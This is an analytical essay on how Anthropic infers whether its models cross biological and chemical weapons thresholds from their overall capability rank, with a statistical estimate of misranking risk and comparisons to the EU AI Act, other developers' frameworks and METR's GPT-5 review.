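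Anthropic had treated Sonnet 4.6 as dangerous only as a precaution, so the presumption doesn't depend on proof that any of these models has the ability. The presumption can also be wrong about a particular skill. In an RNA sequence design test that Anthropic uses for a higher threshold, Sonnet 5's best designs scored lower than Sonnet 4.6's.

If the presumption is wrong, Anthropic spends money on safeguards it doesn't need, and its filters block some legitimate work in biology and chemistry. Anthropic can correct the mistake by relaxing the filters once it has better evidence.

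Signs of general strength have led Anthropic to take other precautions too. Early in the training of Mythos Preview, it expected the model to be very capable, so for the first time it spent 24 hours checking a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. If that expectation had been wrong, the check would have delayed wider use by only a day.

### Skipping costly studies of weaker models

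A higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons that could cause a catastrophe. A model crosses it if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need. Anthropic had experts probe Mythos Preview for dangerous abilities and ran uplift trials, which measure how much a model's help improves people's performance on a task. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold because it was poor at open-ended scientific reasoning and at telling feasible plans from infeasible ones.

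Anthropic allows itself to omit such studies for models that don't advance its frontier, and it omitted them for Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic reasoned that the model had not crossed the threshold because it was weaker than Mythos Preview, which had been fully tested and had not crossed it.

An error here could lead Anthropic to release a model with too little protection, which is more serious than adding a needless safeguard. Anthropic would also have skipped the study most likely to reveal the mistake.

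The chance that the weaker model is nevertheless better at the dangerous ability depends on how far it trails and on how well the general score predicts that ability. Suppose that the general score and the dangerous ability have a correlation of r across models, and that the untested model trails the tested one by d standard deviations on the general score. The tested model's expected lead in the dangerous ability is then r × d. The part of the ability that the general score doesn't predict has a variance of 1 − r² for each model, so the difference between the two models varies around the expected lead with a standard deviation of √(2(1 − r²)). If the distributions are normal,

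chance that the weaker model is more dangerous = Φ(−r × d / √(2(1 − r²)))

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

| Correlation | Trails by 0.5 | Trails by 1 | Trails by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40% | 30% | 14% |
| 0.8 | 32% | 17% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 23% | 7% | 0.2% |

This formula applies to two models whose scores differ by a known amount, unlike the formula for reversed pairs. Nobody has published the correlation between Anthropic's index and the ability to develop new weapons. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 for hazardous cyber knowledge, but they tested much older models, and knowledge is probably easier to predict than success in a long research project.

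The size of the gap between two models' scores matters as much as the correlation. Mythos Preview led Opus 4.7 by roughly 4 to 5 points on Anthropic's index. If the standard deviation across models is 10 points, which is only an assumption, the lead is a little under half a standard deviation. With a correlation of 0.8, the chance that Opus 4.7 was better at a given dangerous ability is then about a third. A lead of 2 standard deviations would bring the chance down to 3%, but that corresponds to about a year and a half of progress at the old pace. Overall rank is therefore good evidence about a model that is far behind, but Anthropic has used it for models released within months of the one it tested fully.

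A model can be more dangerous than Mythos Preview and still fall short of the threshold. Suppose Mythos Preview is as good at the dangerous ability as its general score predicts, and the threshold is half a standard deviation above that level. With a correlation of 0.8, a model whose general score is half a standard deviation lower has about a 7% chance of crossing the threshold. This is much lower than 32%, but the cumulative risk grows if Anthropic keeps using the rule. For three such models with independent errors, the chance that at least one crosses the threshold is nearly 20%. These figures are invented, and outsiders can't replace them with real ones because Anthropic has not said how far below the threshold it thinks Mythos Preview was.

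The formula is symmetrical, so the presumption about CB-1 is just as likely to be wrong for a model that leads by the same margin, and only the consequences of the errors differ.

### The tests that Anthropic still runs

In addition to overall rank, Anthropic has results from five automated biology tests that it ran on each of the three models. The tests cover planning long virology tasks, answering virology questions that include images, getting DNA designs past the screening used by gene-synthesis companies, designing RNA sequences, and predicting which altered virus shells will assemble. Anthropic also ran cyber and behaviour tests, but no chemical weapons tests with experts.

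Anthropic published 21 scores for Opus 4.8 from the five biology tests, alongside Mythos Preview's. Mythos Preview did better on 16, the models tied on three, and Opus 4.8 did better on two. Their order was fairly but not perfectly consistent, as the imperfect correlation would suggest.

Anthropic examined both exceptions and decided that neither indicated a greater danger. On the DNA screening test, Opus 4.8 succeeded for seven of ten pathogens and Mythos Preview for none, but Anthropic found that the automatic grader had wrongly penalised a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview. On the RNA test, Opus 4.8 was slightly better at predicting how well all the sequences would work. Anthropic then added a measure for the top 5% of sequences, the only ones a laboratory would develop. Opus 4.8 did much worse than Mythos Preview on this measure, with a correlation of −0.03 compared with 0.21.

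Both explanations are plausible, but Anthropic looked for them because the results contradicted the general ranking. If the grader had wrongly penalised Opus 4.8, the result would have fit the ranking, and Anthropic might not have checked it. Sandefur and Wadhwa made the same criticism of the World Bank's choice of methods for Doing Business. When people check only surprising results, the direct tests agree with the overall score more than they should.

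Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated tests, and slightly better on some, so the tests didn't support the claim that Opus 5 was weaker. Anthropic relied instead on an experiment in which a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that attach to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. Opus 5 tried twice and got stuck checking its own work, delivering 17 unranked designs the first time and none the second.

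This experiment is more relevant than an overall score because CB-2 concerns long, open-ended research. But it consisted of three runs on one task, and the two Opus 5 runs used an early version of the model. It also showed a large difference that the automated tests had missed, which is a reason to doubt that they can replace the studies Anthropic skipped.

### Compute thresholds and other developers

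The European Union's AI Act also uses a single number to identify models that need closer examination. If a developer uses more than 10^25 operations to train a general-purpose model, the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. The developer must then test it for serious risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can contest the classification, and the European Commission can add models below the limit based on other criteria, such as benchmark results or the number of business users.

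The EU's rule resembles Anthropic's presumption about CB-1 because in both, a high number leads to more precautions. Training compute has the advantage that developers can estimate it before training starts, and nobody can change it by choosing different benchmarks. But better training methods let developers get more ability from the same compute, so a fixed limit misses increasingly capable models. The Commission can reduce this problem by adding models, if someone notices which ones to add.

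Other developers have used overall measures mainly to decide when to test. In its first safety framework, published in 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test models again after every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training compute that also accounts for improvements in training methods. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy used a fourfold increase. In their 2025 frameworks, Google DeepMind and OpenAI set a separate threshold for each danger, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons.

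METR came closer to Anthropic's current practice in its 2025 review of GPT-5. It used the model's time horizon as part of the case that GPT-5 couldn't greatly accelerate AI research. This is safer than inferring biological weapons risk from a model's overall rank, because the time-horizon tasks are largely software and research engineering, the kind of work that would have to speed up for AI research to accelerate.
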